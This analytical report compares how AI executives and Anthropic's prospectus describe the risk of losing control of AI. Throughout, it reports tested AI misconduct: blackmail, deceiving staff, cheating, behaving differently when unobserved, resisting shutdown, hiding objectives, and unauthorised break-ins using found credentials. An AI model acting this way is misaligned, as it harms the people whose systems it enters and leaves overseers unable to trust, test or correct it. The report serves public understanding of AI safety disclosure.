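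Amodei rejects the claim that people can't lose control of AI because developers train it to do what people ask. He replies that models have already shown deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating, and that training them is more like growing something than building it. He also rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power. On that view, power helps with nearly all the tasks a model is trained on, so the model learns to seek it everywhere. He considers this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof. It assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they train on.

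He is concerned about a weaker claim, that models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of those behaviors will be persistent and destructive, and that the harm will grow with the models' abilities. An AI might imitate the rebellions it has read about in science fiction. It might decide that exterminating humanity is justified because humans eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat all other players.

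Amodei then describes Claude's behavior in tests, including the blackmail that Clark told Congress about. In one experiment, he reports, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude deceived and undermined the company's employees. In another, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided it must be a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved this by telling Claude that it should cheat because this would help the company understand its training environments. Critics say that such experiments entrap the model. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real production environments.

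He also admits a weakness in the tests that companies run before releasing a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized during some of these tests that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse, so a dangerous model might pass the tests.

Amodei's essay does as well on the four questions as Clark's written testimony. It names the risk of AI acting against human intentions, applies it to Anthropic's own models and was unprompted, but it gives no likelihood. Amodei writes that nothing in it is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", though he also calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He hopes that laws requiring companies to disclose more will show over time how likely misalignment is.

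Amodei didn't describe the cheating experiment at Davos because he didn't have room, but his 20,000-word essay had room for a percentage estimate of the risk and didn't include one. He gave interviewers percentages both before and after the essay, so he seems to give them only when asked.

Amodei discusses the risk of AI autonomy first and begins each later chapter by supposing that the earlier problems are solved. The order of the risks therefore follows the logic of his argument, and a reader can't infer from it that he fears a rogue AI more than a terrorist with an AI's help.

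### What readers learned from the essay

News coverage changed the order of the essay's warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, written from an advance copy, listed job losses first, followed by terrorism, authoritarian governments and AI companies. It had no heading for AI acting on its own, the essay's first subject. The blackmail test appeared in parentheses in the last bullet, as an example of something companies might be tempted to hide. Kahn's headline in Fortune recommended the essay "more for his remedies than his warnings".

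Some critics thought Amodei had softened the subject. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to his description of some worried people as "quasi-religious". Mowshowitz also agreed with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Amodei's essay plays down the central danger while calling it "autonomy risks". The chapter on these risks discusses the extermination of humanity, so the label sounds mild.

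Quartz read the essay as "a positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly. That fits the marketing explanation, and Amodei does write at length about Anthropic's safety methods. But he also reports that the company's model blackmailed people in tests and can tell when it is being tested, which might not reassure customers.

### Four keynotes in one day

Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Pichai all spoke at the India AI Impact Summit on February 19, 2026. The setting was the same and the audience much the same, so the differences between their speeches must come mostly from the speakers and their companies.

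In *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) divided his remarks into being bold, being responsible and working together. He described responsibility as giving everyone access to AI, preparing workers for economic change and earning trust. His example of earning trust was SynthID, a Google tool that helps people check whether content is authentic. Modi's concerns at the summit included watermarking and child safety, according to PMO India (2026). Pichai said governments should address "key risks" but didn't say what they were.

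Amodei spoke for a little over five minutes. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he said he was concerned about "the autonomous behavior" of AI models, their misuse and economic displacement. He didn't explain what autonomous behavior might lead to. Later he offered to work with India on testing models for safety, and said he saw an even stronger opportunity to study the economic questions together. He listed control first but gave it less attention than jobs. In a separate on-stage conversation that day, he said AI systems must act "in a way that's under human control", according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026).

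Altman made the most dramatic forecast. He said early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centers might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them. He said such an AI could eventually run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me". Altman gave only half a sentence to whether people could control it, saying OpenAI would still need to "solve difficult technical alignment challenges". He then quickly turned to the resilience of society as a whole, with the example of people using AI to make pathogens.

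Altman did describe a political catastrophe. He said that sharing control of AI means accepting that some things will go wrong in exchange for not having "one thing go mega wrong", by which he meant permanent totalitarian rule. He also worried about superintelligence "aligned with dictators", as Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) records. An AI aligned with a dictator does what its owner wants, so this is the opposite of losing control. Altman made the same switch, from AI taking over to people having too much power, in his unscripted Fox News interview in 2024. Since he did it in a live answer as well as a prepared speech, speechwriters are probably not the cause. He may consider concentrated power the greater danger, or he may have found a reply that works in every setting.

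Two news agencies reported this speech very differently. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026), based on an AFP report, took its headline from a remark in Altman's closing lines. The Tribune's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026), from the Indian agency ANI, led with his praise for the host country. It quoted his three guiding beliefs at length but replaced the sentence about alignment with an ellipsis.

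### Hassabis on stage and with the BBC

In his keynote, Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence might arrive within five years. He said it would have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He called for humility, "good guardrails and monitoring systems", and research into making sure AI systems "serve the purposes that we want". That last phrase touches on misalignment, but Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) does not discuss what would happen if the research failed.

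He was much more direct in a BBC interview at the same summit. He said that research into the threats from AI was urgent and that strong safeguards were crucial against the gravest dangers from increasingly autonomous systems, according to Bernama's *Google's AI Boss Calls for More Research on Threats Posed by AI* (2026). The two main risks he named were bad actors using AI to do harm and autonomous systems doing things nobody intended as they became more capable, according to Mugglehead's *Google DeepMind CEO warns of peril should we lose control of AI*.

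This is one of the closest comparisons available, because the speaker, event and week are the same. The difference probably comes from the format, since a ceremonial speech leaves room for little besides a hopeful message, while a reporter asks what could go wrong. Hassabis can't have changed his mind about AI between the two appearances, and he wasn't hiding his concern from the ministers, who could read the BBC that Friday. But the audiences also differed, and a BBC interviewer is likely to be more interested in danger than in Google's business in India.

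The table compares ten summit statements. None of them gives a likelihood for loss of control, so it has no column for that.

| Speaker and occasion | Format | Loss of control named? | Place among the risks listed | Own models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pichai, Paris 2025 | Speech | No | – | – |
| Altman, Paris 2025 | Answer on stage | No | – | – |
| Amodei, Paris 2025 | Written statement | Yes | Under the second of three topics, after misuse | Partly |
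| Amodei, Davos 2026 | Moderated session | Yes | First of five | Partly |
| Hassabis, Davos 2026 | Moderated session | Hinted at | After misuse | Partly |
| Amodei, Delhi 2026 | Speech | Briefly | First of three | No |
| Altman, Delhi 2026 | Speech | Hinted at | Half a sentence, before misuse | Partly |
| Hassabis, Delhi 2026 | Speech | Hinted at | – | No |
| Hassabis, Delhi 2026 | BBC interview | Yes | Second of two | No |
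| Pichai, Delhi 2026 | Speech | No | – | – |

The speaker is a better predictor than the host's theme of whether loss of control comes up. Amodei named it every time and Pichai never did, whether the summit's theme was action or impact. But the theme may affect how much a speaker says after naming the risk. In Paris, Amodei criticized the summit in a written statement. In Delhi, he thanked Modi, briefly mentioned autonomous behavior and moved on to partnerships.

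He also had business there. Anthropic had opened an office in Bengaluru that week and announced a partnership with Infosys, a large Indian technology company. Pichai talked about Google's $15 billion investment in Indian infrastructure, Hassabis about supplying Gemini models through the conglomerate Reliance, and Altman about the 100 million Indians who use ChatGPT every week. The Paris summit had also ended with a "business day", held at a start-up incubator, which reminded Axios of a technology trade show. Governments regulate AI, but they also buy it and help decide where companies can build, so executives are partly selling to them when they speak at summits.

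### System cards and the launch stage

At a launch, a company can leave the warnings to the system card, a technical report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. AI developers often publish one with a new model. Amodei says Anthropic's often run to hundreds of pages, and that the company could have put that effort into "maximal commercial advantage". People watching a launch want to know whether the model will write their software, while the system card is read by researchers, rival developers and some journalists, few of whom are deciding whether to buy.

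An executive can be enthusiastic on stage without concealing anything because the company has disclosed the bad behavior in writing, often in far more detail than a speech could hold. But a disclosure in the middle of a very long document reaches people only if someone picks it out. Amodei writes that Anthropic has sometimes "broadcasted" worrying behavior "more loudly", and gives blackmail as the example.

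The blackmail result shows that one finding can come up in several settings. Clark described it to a House committee in June 2025. At Davos the following January, Minton Beddoes cited the deception that models had shown over the past year and asked whether it had changed Amodei's mind. Amodei's essay then described the blackmail result again as evidence that AI is hard to control. Technical findings that may never come up at a launch can therefore lead to questions months later, in settings where the executive has to respond.

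As Amodei's essay makes clear, if a model can recognize a test and behave well during it, a reassuring system card may show only that the model recognized the test. His doubts about pre-release testing apply to the safety results companies publish at launch, but a customer who reads only the announcement won't see those doubts.

### The fortnight of June 2026

Within two weeks in early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI development and released their most powerful models to date. Anthropic's paper was called *When AI builds itself*. In the same two weeks, the companies also offered developers free tools or free usage and filed confidential drafts of their share prospectuses, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*.

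Anthropic wrote its papers for policymakers and researchers, released its models and free tools for developers, and sent its confidential drafts to the SEC. The public could compare the warnings with the releases but couldn't see the drafts, so it couldn't check whether Anthropic was describing the danger to the regulator as it did in its papers.

As Stan wrote, "the tension is hard to miss". A company that thinks AI is advancing too fast could start by delaying its own next model. Amodei had already said at Davos that Anthropic couldn't slow down while adversaries kept going. On that reasoning, it is consistent to call for everyone to slow down while continuing to release models, because a company that stopped alone would lose its place and might change little else. But an insincere company would do the same. A company gives up almost nothing by calling for a global slowdown when no government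 is about to impose one, so the call is weak evidence of sincerity. Holding back a finished model while competitors released theirs would be much stronger evidence, and neither company did so that fortnight.

The subject of Anthropic's paper also makes it hard to separate the warning from the advertisement. AI that can build its successor is dangerous because people may lose the ability to follow or correct what it does, but developers would also pay a lot for a model that codes that well. Amodei wrote in his January essay that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and that he could feel "the clock ticking down". Axios reported that AI did 90% of the programming behind the company's products, directly below a line about how much Silicon Valley and corporate executives were talking about those products.

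## What leaders say on earnings calls and to investors in person

A company runs its own earnings call, as it does a product launch, but on the call it also takes questions from outside analysts who are paid to find weaknesses in the business. In July 2026, analysts got Pichai to concede that Google's models had room to improve at coding. They seem much less interested in whether people can keep control of those models.

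### SpaceX's first call

SpaceX held its first earnings call as a listed company on August 4, 2026. The call was a likely occasion for loss of control to come up. SpaceX makes Grok, and weeks earlier Musk had told The Economist that humans were unlikely to stay in control, and OpenAI had disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face.

The official transcript, SpaceX (2026), does not contain "loss of control", "misalignment", "alignment", "existential", "catastrophic" or "superintelligence" in either the prepared remarks or the answers. "Safety" appears once, in Musk's answer to a shareholder's question about the version of Starship meant to land people on the Moon. He said that frequent launches would soon bring the "level of safety needed for humans", referring to passengers.

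Nobody raised the subject using other words either. The table lists the eight analysts' questions, then the four shareholder questions that SpaceX's head of investor relations read out.

| Questioner | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs | Starlink's contracts with companies and governments |
| Morgan Stanley | Permits, chips and turbines for data centers; the market for robots |
| Citigroup | Capital spending |
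| Bank of America | Lessons from Starship's 13th flight |
| JP Morgan | Building data centers faster; the price of computing power |
| Deutsche Bank | How SpaceX will reach $100 billion in annualized revenue |
| UBS | Mobile service; how much computing power Grok needs |
| Evercore ISI | Mobile service in the United States |
| Shareholder | Progress on the lunar lander |
| Shareholder | Products planned with Cursor, an AI coding company SpaceX was buying |
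| Shareholder | How soon new satellites will improve Starlink |
| Shareholder | Whether the heat shield is Starship's hardest remaining problem |

Several of these questions were about building and selling AI, but none of the analysts asked whether Grok could do what OpenAI's agent had just done, or how SpaceX would find out. The shareholder questions are weaker evidence because SpaceX read out only some of those it had received, and the rest may have included one about Grok's safety.

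The only general mention of risk was the usual opening disclaimer, which referred listeners to SpaceX's filings. An executive could fairly argue that the filings cover the dangers and that they needn't be repeated on the call, much as a company launching a model puts bad test results in the system card rather than the announcement.

### What Musk tells investors about very capable AI

On the August call, Musk said he wasn't sure there would be anything digital that AI couldn't do by the end of 2027. He called Anthropic's Claude 4.5 a shock to the system and said AI from two years ago felt like something for a museum.

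He had made similar forecasts to interviewers but drew different conclusions from them. In February he told Patel that nobody could expect to keep control of AI with a million times as much intelligence as people have. In August, when Morgan Stanley's analyst asked how robots fit into SpaceX's market, Musk said that robots could build factories on the Moon, which would make it possible to launch enough intelligence into space to reach 1,000 times the economy of Earth. "Probably maybe even one million times," he added. Then he asked "how much intelligence would you like" as humanity moves towards Kardashev 2, the stage at which a civilization uses all the energy of its star.

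Musk described much the same future to both audiences, although one figure compares AI with human intelligence and the other with the size of an economy. Patel had asked whether humans would still be in charge of that future, while the analyst had asked about the size of the market.

The next call, on October 20, was similar. According to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call, Musk said in his opening remarks that AI agents would far outnumber people and each use much more bandwidth than a person does. He concluded that demand for bandwidth could grow a thousandfold within three to five years, which would be good for Starlink. He also said SpaceX was about to offer businesses Grok Bot, an agent they could use like a virtual employee. He discussed how often people use it and how much revenue it might bring in, but not how an employer would supervise or stop it.

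Musk also readily gives investors probabilities. He put the chance that Starship's next flight would succeed at more than 50%. He said that having over 20 gigawatts of computing power in 2027 was unlikely but the chance was no longer zero. In August he had said there was a "non-zero chance" of SpaceX reaching $1 trillion in revenue by 2029. When The Economist asked him for the odds of killer robots wiping out humanity, he likewise answered only, "It's not zero." So a general reluctance to put numbers on uncertain events doesn't explain the lack of a figure for catastrophe on these calls.

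At the end of January 2025, Musk told Tesla's investors that self-driving cars and humanoid robots could make it "the most valuable company in the world by far", as Fortune (2025) reported. About a month later, he told Rogan that AI had an 80% chance of a good outcome and a 20% chance of annihilation. The two forecasts are compatible, because Tesla could become enormously valuable if the outcome is good, but a shareholder deciding what Tesla is worth would still want to know about the 20% chance of annihilation.

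### Superintelligence as a product

On earnings calls, AI executives often use "superintelligence" as the name of something they are selling, whereas in the safety debate it usually means an AI so much more capable than humans that people may not be able to control it.

In prepared remarks in October 2025, Zuckerberg said he was focused on making Meta the leading frontier AI lab and "building personal superintelligence for everyone", according to the company's transcript. He also told investors that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five or seven. CTech reports that he wanted to "front-load" spending on computing capacity in case superintelligence came early.

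Zuckerberg reasoned that since nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, Meta should build data centers in case it arrives early. People who worry about losing control of AI make the same argument about safety research. In January 2026 he predicted a "major AI acceleration" that year, and Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion (Goldman, 2026, *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*).

By October 2026 SpaceX had renamed its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence. The unit brought in $7.56 billion that quarter, about 52% of SpaceX's revenue. The word "superintelligence" doesn't appear in the August transcript and would appear often in the October one, but mostly because of the new name.

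### Musk's "robot army"

Musk's most alarming phrase on an earnings call was "robot army". In October 2025, he told Tesla's investors that he wouldn't feel comfortable building the one he planned without "at least a strong influence". Out of context, this could sound like a warning that the robots might get out of control.

Musk meant his own influence over Tesla. The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* reports that he wanted a stake of at least 20%, which he thought would give him enough control over strategy without making him too powerful. Tesla was asking shareholders to approve a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion. ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise shareholders on how to vote, had recommended rejecting it, and Musk described them as "corporate terrorists" on the same call.

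Musk was therefore worried about who would command the robots, and he assumed they would obey. Altman has also shifted from talking about runaway AI to talking about powerful people, but Musk was proposing that he himself should have the power.

Millions of obedient robots would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and shareholders might reasonably want to know who would be giving the orders. But Musk raised this concern while campaigning for votes that would increase his own stake, so it is weak evidence of what he feared. It also fits badly with what he said in the following months, because a 20% stake in Tesla won't help if humans can't control AI that is much smarter than they are.

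### Analysts ask Pichai to go faster

In July 2026, analysts worried about Alphabet's AI used its earnings call to ask about competition and the pace of releases. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but still hadn't. Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked whether Gemini was still competitive and why Google was slower than others to release models, according to IT之家's *皮查伊驳斥谷歌AI落后论调，透露Gemini 4将近乎按月迭代* (2026), a Chinese report of the call. Pichai replied that Google's models had always been at the frontier, but he admitted that they could be better at coding, including coding done by agents. Ross Sandler of Barclays also asked about the pace of releases, and Pichai said that updates in the Gemini 4 series would come almost monthly.

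*Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026) also led with the concession on coding and Pichai's denial that Google was losing. Anmuth got a specific admission about a weakness in Google's models, which is more than most podcast hosts have managed. There is no obvious reason an analyst couldn't get an equally specific answer about loss of control.

The analysts were pressing Pichai to release models faster, six months after Hassabis had said at Davos that he would prefer slower progress. Investors who are anxious about a delay of a few weeks make it hard for Google to slow down. Pichai could have told Anmuth that some delays are worthwhile, but that would have sounded like an excuse for a late product.

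On October 28, Pichai himself raised a more worrying subject, recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. In his prepared remarks, he said AI could now help Google train and release models faster, and that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed this up further over the next 12 months, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a machine translation of the call into Chinese. Anthropic had warned about recursive self-improvement in June, and Hassabis had raised its risks at Davos.

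Pichai treated self-improvement as good news and went straight on to say that more models, including cheaper ones, were coming soon. He may have meant something milder than Hassabis did. He had just said that Google's Chrome, advertising and search teams were using a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, and people still run those teams. It would have been useful for an analyst to ask which kind of self-improvement he meant.

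Pichai came closest to caution in that passage when discussing Carbon, the stronger model that Google announced the same day. Google was giving it first to selected cybersecurity defenders, and the US government was testing it. He had just praised its skill at cybersecurity, so the worry was probably misuse by hackers.

On Fridman's podcast the year before, Pichai had called the underlying risk from AI "pretty high". He could have changed his mind since then, but the questions alone could explain the contrast, since Fridman had asked him about p(doom) and the analysts asked him why Gemini was late.

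Complete transcripts, such as Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), are the better source for what Pichai says to investors because they include the analysts' questions. Google's blog also publishes a version of each call, but *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) contains only an edited copy of his opening remarks. A reader of the blog would have missed the exchanges with Anmuth and Sandler.

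### Who is responsible for the silence

Loss of control didn't come up on SpaceX's August call, in either the prepared remarks or the unscripted answers, even though Musk strayed far enough from the questions to describe factories on the Moon. Vetting by lawyers therefore doesn't seem to explain the silence, though lawyers may have warned him off the subject in advance. He and Shotwell did hold back on other subjects. Musk wouldn't discuss plans for Cursor because regulators hadn't finished reviewing the purchase, and Shotwell refused to say what a ground network for mobile phones would cost.

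The analysts' choice of questions probably explains more. Leaders rarely volunteer warnings in interviews either, and none of the twelve questions or sets of questions on SpaceX's call was about catastrophe or control. That is only one call, but if leaders mostly discuss losing control when asked, and analysts don't ask, we should expect very little about it on earnings calls, whatever the leaders believe.

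That excuse doesn't apply to the prepared remarks, where executives choose the topics. Pichai brought up self-improving AI, and Musk said that agents would outnumber people. Both are common reasons for fearing a loss of control, but each executive discussed only the commercial benefits.

Analysts ask for numbers they can use in financial models, as Musk acknowledged when the UBS analyst asked him several questions at once. He said that someone building a model has "to plug in some number here", and estimated that about 10% of SpaceX's computing power would go to training Grok. A 20% chance of annihilation is harder to use in a model because annihilation would affect every company about equally, so the figure wouldn't help a fund choose between SpaceX and Alphabet.

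This is a decent reason not to ask about extinction, but a poor one not to ask about smaller failures. If a company's agent breaks into another firm's servers, the company could face lawsuits, lose customers or have to withdraw a product while competitors keep selling theirs. Analysts are supposed to look for such company-specific risks. SpaceX was also selling computing power to Anthropic and Google, so a serious incident at either could reduce SpaceX's revenue.

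Shareholders were watching AI closely in August, but for other reasons. SpaceX's shares had fallen below their $135 IPO price, and investors wanted Musk "to deliver AI advancements", according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The shares fell more than 8% in after-hours trading on the day of the call, although revenue had beaten expectations. An executive in that position has little reason to raise dangers nobody has mentioned.

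Anthropic's first earnings calls should be a better test, since Amodei has given several interviewers a percentage when asked. If he repeats his 10 to 25% estimate to an analyst who asks, that would suggest other executives have been silent mostly because analysts didn't ask. If he refuses, the audience or the lawyers would seem a more important reason for the silence.

### Private meetings with investors

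Much less is known about what companies tell investors in private. SpaceX gave at least two investor presentations around the time of its listing in June 2026, which Shotwell and the chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, attended. GMT8 Press' *SpaceX plans to launch a demonstration of space AI infrastructure in 2027* (2026) repeats media reports, based on two unnamed people who were there, that executives outlined a plan to demonstrate AI computing in orbit by the end of 2027. The reports don't mention AI risk, but this doesn't mean that nobody raised it, since journalists had an obvious interest in the orbital plan.

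OpenAI and Anthropic raised most of their money in private meetings, and there are no public transcripts of those meetings or of Anthropic's presentations before it went public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Amodei gave investors the same odds he gave interviewers, or whether investors asked him for them.

Farrell and Gibbons's model suggests that a company may have a reason to play the risk down to investors in private. But someone investing billions of dollars can ask for internal test results and question the researchers who ran them, which a listener to an earnings call can't do. Lying to that investor could also bring legal penalties, because securities fraud is illegal in private sales too. Regulation FD doesn't cover unlisted companies, so private investors may well have heard franker answers than Anthropic's new public shareholders will.

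## What the share prospectuses say

People who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 had the prospectus but couldn't question the company's researchers, as a large private investor might have done. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, refers buyers to the risk factors that begin on page 26. By Ortutay's page counts, the risk factors fill more than a quarter of the document, compared with about 15% of SpaceX's.

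The company and its lawyers had months to choose their words, with no host or analyst waiting for an answer. The exact wording of a prospectus is therefore better evidence than that of a live interview.

### The sentence about humanity

Most of the press coverage focused on one sentence, which Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) prints in full. The 61-word sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic then names some other groups that share the concern that sufficiently advanced AI could endanger humanity if people don't develop and operate it with appropriate safeguards.

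Mowshowitz describes the sentence correctly, since its subject is "concerns" and its verb is passive. Anthropic reports that some people are worried but doesn't say whether it agrees with them. In September, Semafor had wondered how the lawyers would deal with a risk factor like "we might cause the end of civilization", in which the company is the subject and causes the harm.

The sentence also leaves out who inside Anthropic is worried. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Amodei, whose name is on the cover of the filing, has repeatedly told interviewers that the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe is 10 to 25%. "Within our organization" is an odd way to refer to the chief executive.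 Anthropic could accurately have written that its chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and readers would have been much less likely to skim past it.

The conditions in the sentence soften it further. An investor who reads that the danger comes from AI without appropriate safeguards may conclude that a careful company can avoid it. Other passages in the filing cast doubt on that conclusion.

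### What Anthropic discloses about Claude

Anthropic is much more direct about what its models have already done. It writes that in tests they have tried to avoid being shut down, have hidden or distorted information, and have engaged in "behavior resembling blackmail". It discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Mills, one model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information.

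Anthropic also warns that problems with Claude could spread to later models. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. In a passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic says misaligned behavior in this work could introduce vulnerabilities into "the training of future models". *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes a related warning from page 28 that flaws could end up "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" and be difficult to detect.

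Together, these two passages describe a gradual way of losing control that doesn't require any model to escape. A flawed model helps build its successor and also does some of the safety research that is supposed to find the flaw.

Anthropic then says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". This matters for the sentence about humanity because a company that can't measure alignment well can't be sure that its safeguards are appropriate.

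The table compares seven passages. The law requires prospectuses to include risk factors, so noting whether each statement came unprompted would be of little use. The last column instead shows who would suffer the harm.

| Passage | Grammatical subject | AI acting against human intentions? | Likelihood? | Anthropic's own models? | Harm to whom? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risk | "Concerns" | Partly | No | No | Humanity |
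| Harmful actions "at scale" | AI systems | Yes | No | Partly | Not specified |
| Resisting shutdown and blackmail | AI models | Yes | Already seen in tests | Yes | Not specified |
| Misaligned behavior inside Anthropic | Misaligned behavior | Yes | No | Yes | Anthropic's systems and later models |
| Measuring alignment | Anthropic's ability to measure it | Yes | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Insurance against a catastrophe | Insurers | No | No | No | Anyone left with uninsured losses |
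| Misaligned AI, on page 186 | "Misaligned AI systems" | Yes | No | No | Institutions and the public |

None of the seven passages connects Anthropic's own models to harm to humanity. The first mentions humanity but is about AI in general, while the passages about Claude describe harm to Anthropic's systems or don't say who would be harmed. Anthropic is more direct about misuse. It warns that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. That warning connects the company's product to the deaths of many people, but in a scenario where a person directs the model.

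### Harm to the business and harm to everyone else

Because Item 105 requires a company to explain how each risk affects it or its securities, the filing often describes an alarming risk and then states a mild consequence. In the passage about flaws compounding from one Claude model to the next, Anthropic concludes that its ability to deploy "useful AI models could be adversely affected". In another passage, which Ortutay quotes, Anthropic says its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures. The consequences it lists are safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business".

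Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone except investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The criticism is reasonable for prospectuses in general but less fair to Anthropic, which was disclosing the risks the SEC asks about.

Anthropic also went beyond that question at least once. On page 186, more than 60 pages after the risk factors end, it wrote that misaligned AI could "corrupt institutional decision-making" or cause large-scale harm through actions "not visible or understandable to their users and operators". The passage is about AI in general, but Anthropic makes the claim itself instead of reporting other people's concerns, and doesn't present the harm as a cost to the business. Few investors will have read that far. Item 105 didn't require the passage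 there, and Carpenter was surprised to find it outside the risk factors.

The passage on insurance gives the best idea of how large the harm could be. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic doesn't tell investors here how likely such an incident is, though both probability and magnitude count under *Basic v. Levinson*.

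Harm to humanity could also affect Anthropic's shareholders in a way that wouldn't apply at most companies, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It could therefore give up profits to avoid a danger that would mostly fall on other people. The draft prospectus that The Straits Times described in September had already cautioned that the returns on safety spending were unclear.

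Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic understates how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety. If he is right, the understatement is hard to explain as marketing that uses fear to impress investors. It looks more like tailoring the message to them, because they would pay for the safety measures and a company seeking their money has reason to make those measures sound cheap.

### The founders' letter

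Anthropic's founders take a different tone in their letter to prospective shareholders. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," they write, and anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good". They say they founded the company largely to help the world get the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers.

The founders' sentence sounds weightier than most of the risk factors, but it is less specific. It is about misuse, since AI that people "use for ill" is still under somebody's control. The risk factors, written by the lawyers, are more candid about loss of control than this part of the letter because they describe models that resist being shut down and hide what they are doing.

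The letter and the risk factors serve different purposes. Ortutay observes that Anthropic presents its share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI, and the letter supports that claim. The risk factors are meant to protect the company if something goes wrong, so it has a reason to mention blackmail and stolen passwords there. But buyers can sue over a false statement in either part, so the founders couldn't write whatever they liked.

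### Is the filing candid?

Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning", while Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing the danger down. The length of the risk factors doesn't settle which of them is right. Anthropic's are the longest in Mills' chart, at about 69,800 words, but the next longest, at 50,400, are from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and few people expect quantum computers to escape human control. Meta's filing had 15,600 words, but it dates from 2012. The other two may be longer because prospectuses in general have grown, as well as because of the dangers of AI.

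Mowshowitz says that existential risk appears only briefly, and the sentence about humanity is less than a thousandth of the risk factors. But his commentary on the filing has two parts called "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and a later one called "The Business of Intelligence and Maybe Killing Everyone". So Anthropic raises the subject in several places, but only briefly in each.

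His other complaint is that Anthropic treats alignment problems mostly as prosaic, meaning ordinary engineering defects. The wording partly supports him. One sentence Carpenter quotes warns that AI systems "may contain bugs, errors, or defects or fail to follow instructions", which lists disobedience alongside software bugs. But Anthropic also describes a model that conceals its objectives, which isn't an ordinary defect. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) quotes another passage, in which Anthropic says its AI may "behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

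Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence in the four break-ins of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight, according to Mills. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company had judged the models' behavior misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real. The two statements are compatible, since a model can stick to its task and still be reckless. But the statement Mills reports covers only goals and evasion, where the findings were less worrying.

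Anthropic could also have given investors a rough likelihood. In its August risk report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026). "Low" would have reassured many investors, but it would also have helped anyone suing after a disaster. Leaving a likelihood out of a prospectus therefore doesn't necessarily mean the company is hiding a frightening one.

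On this evidence, Mills is right about how Anthropic describes its own models, since few companies tell prospective investors that their product has tried to avoid being switched off. Mowshowitz is right about the worst outcome, which Anthropic describes in an impersonal sentence that gives no likelihood and doesn't mention that its chief executive is one of the people worried. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that share offerings have to show the risks "very clearly". The passages about Claude mostly meet that standard, but the sentence about humanity doesn't.

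### Self-improvement as a plan and a danger

Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warns investors that AI's contribution to its research could lead to progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

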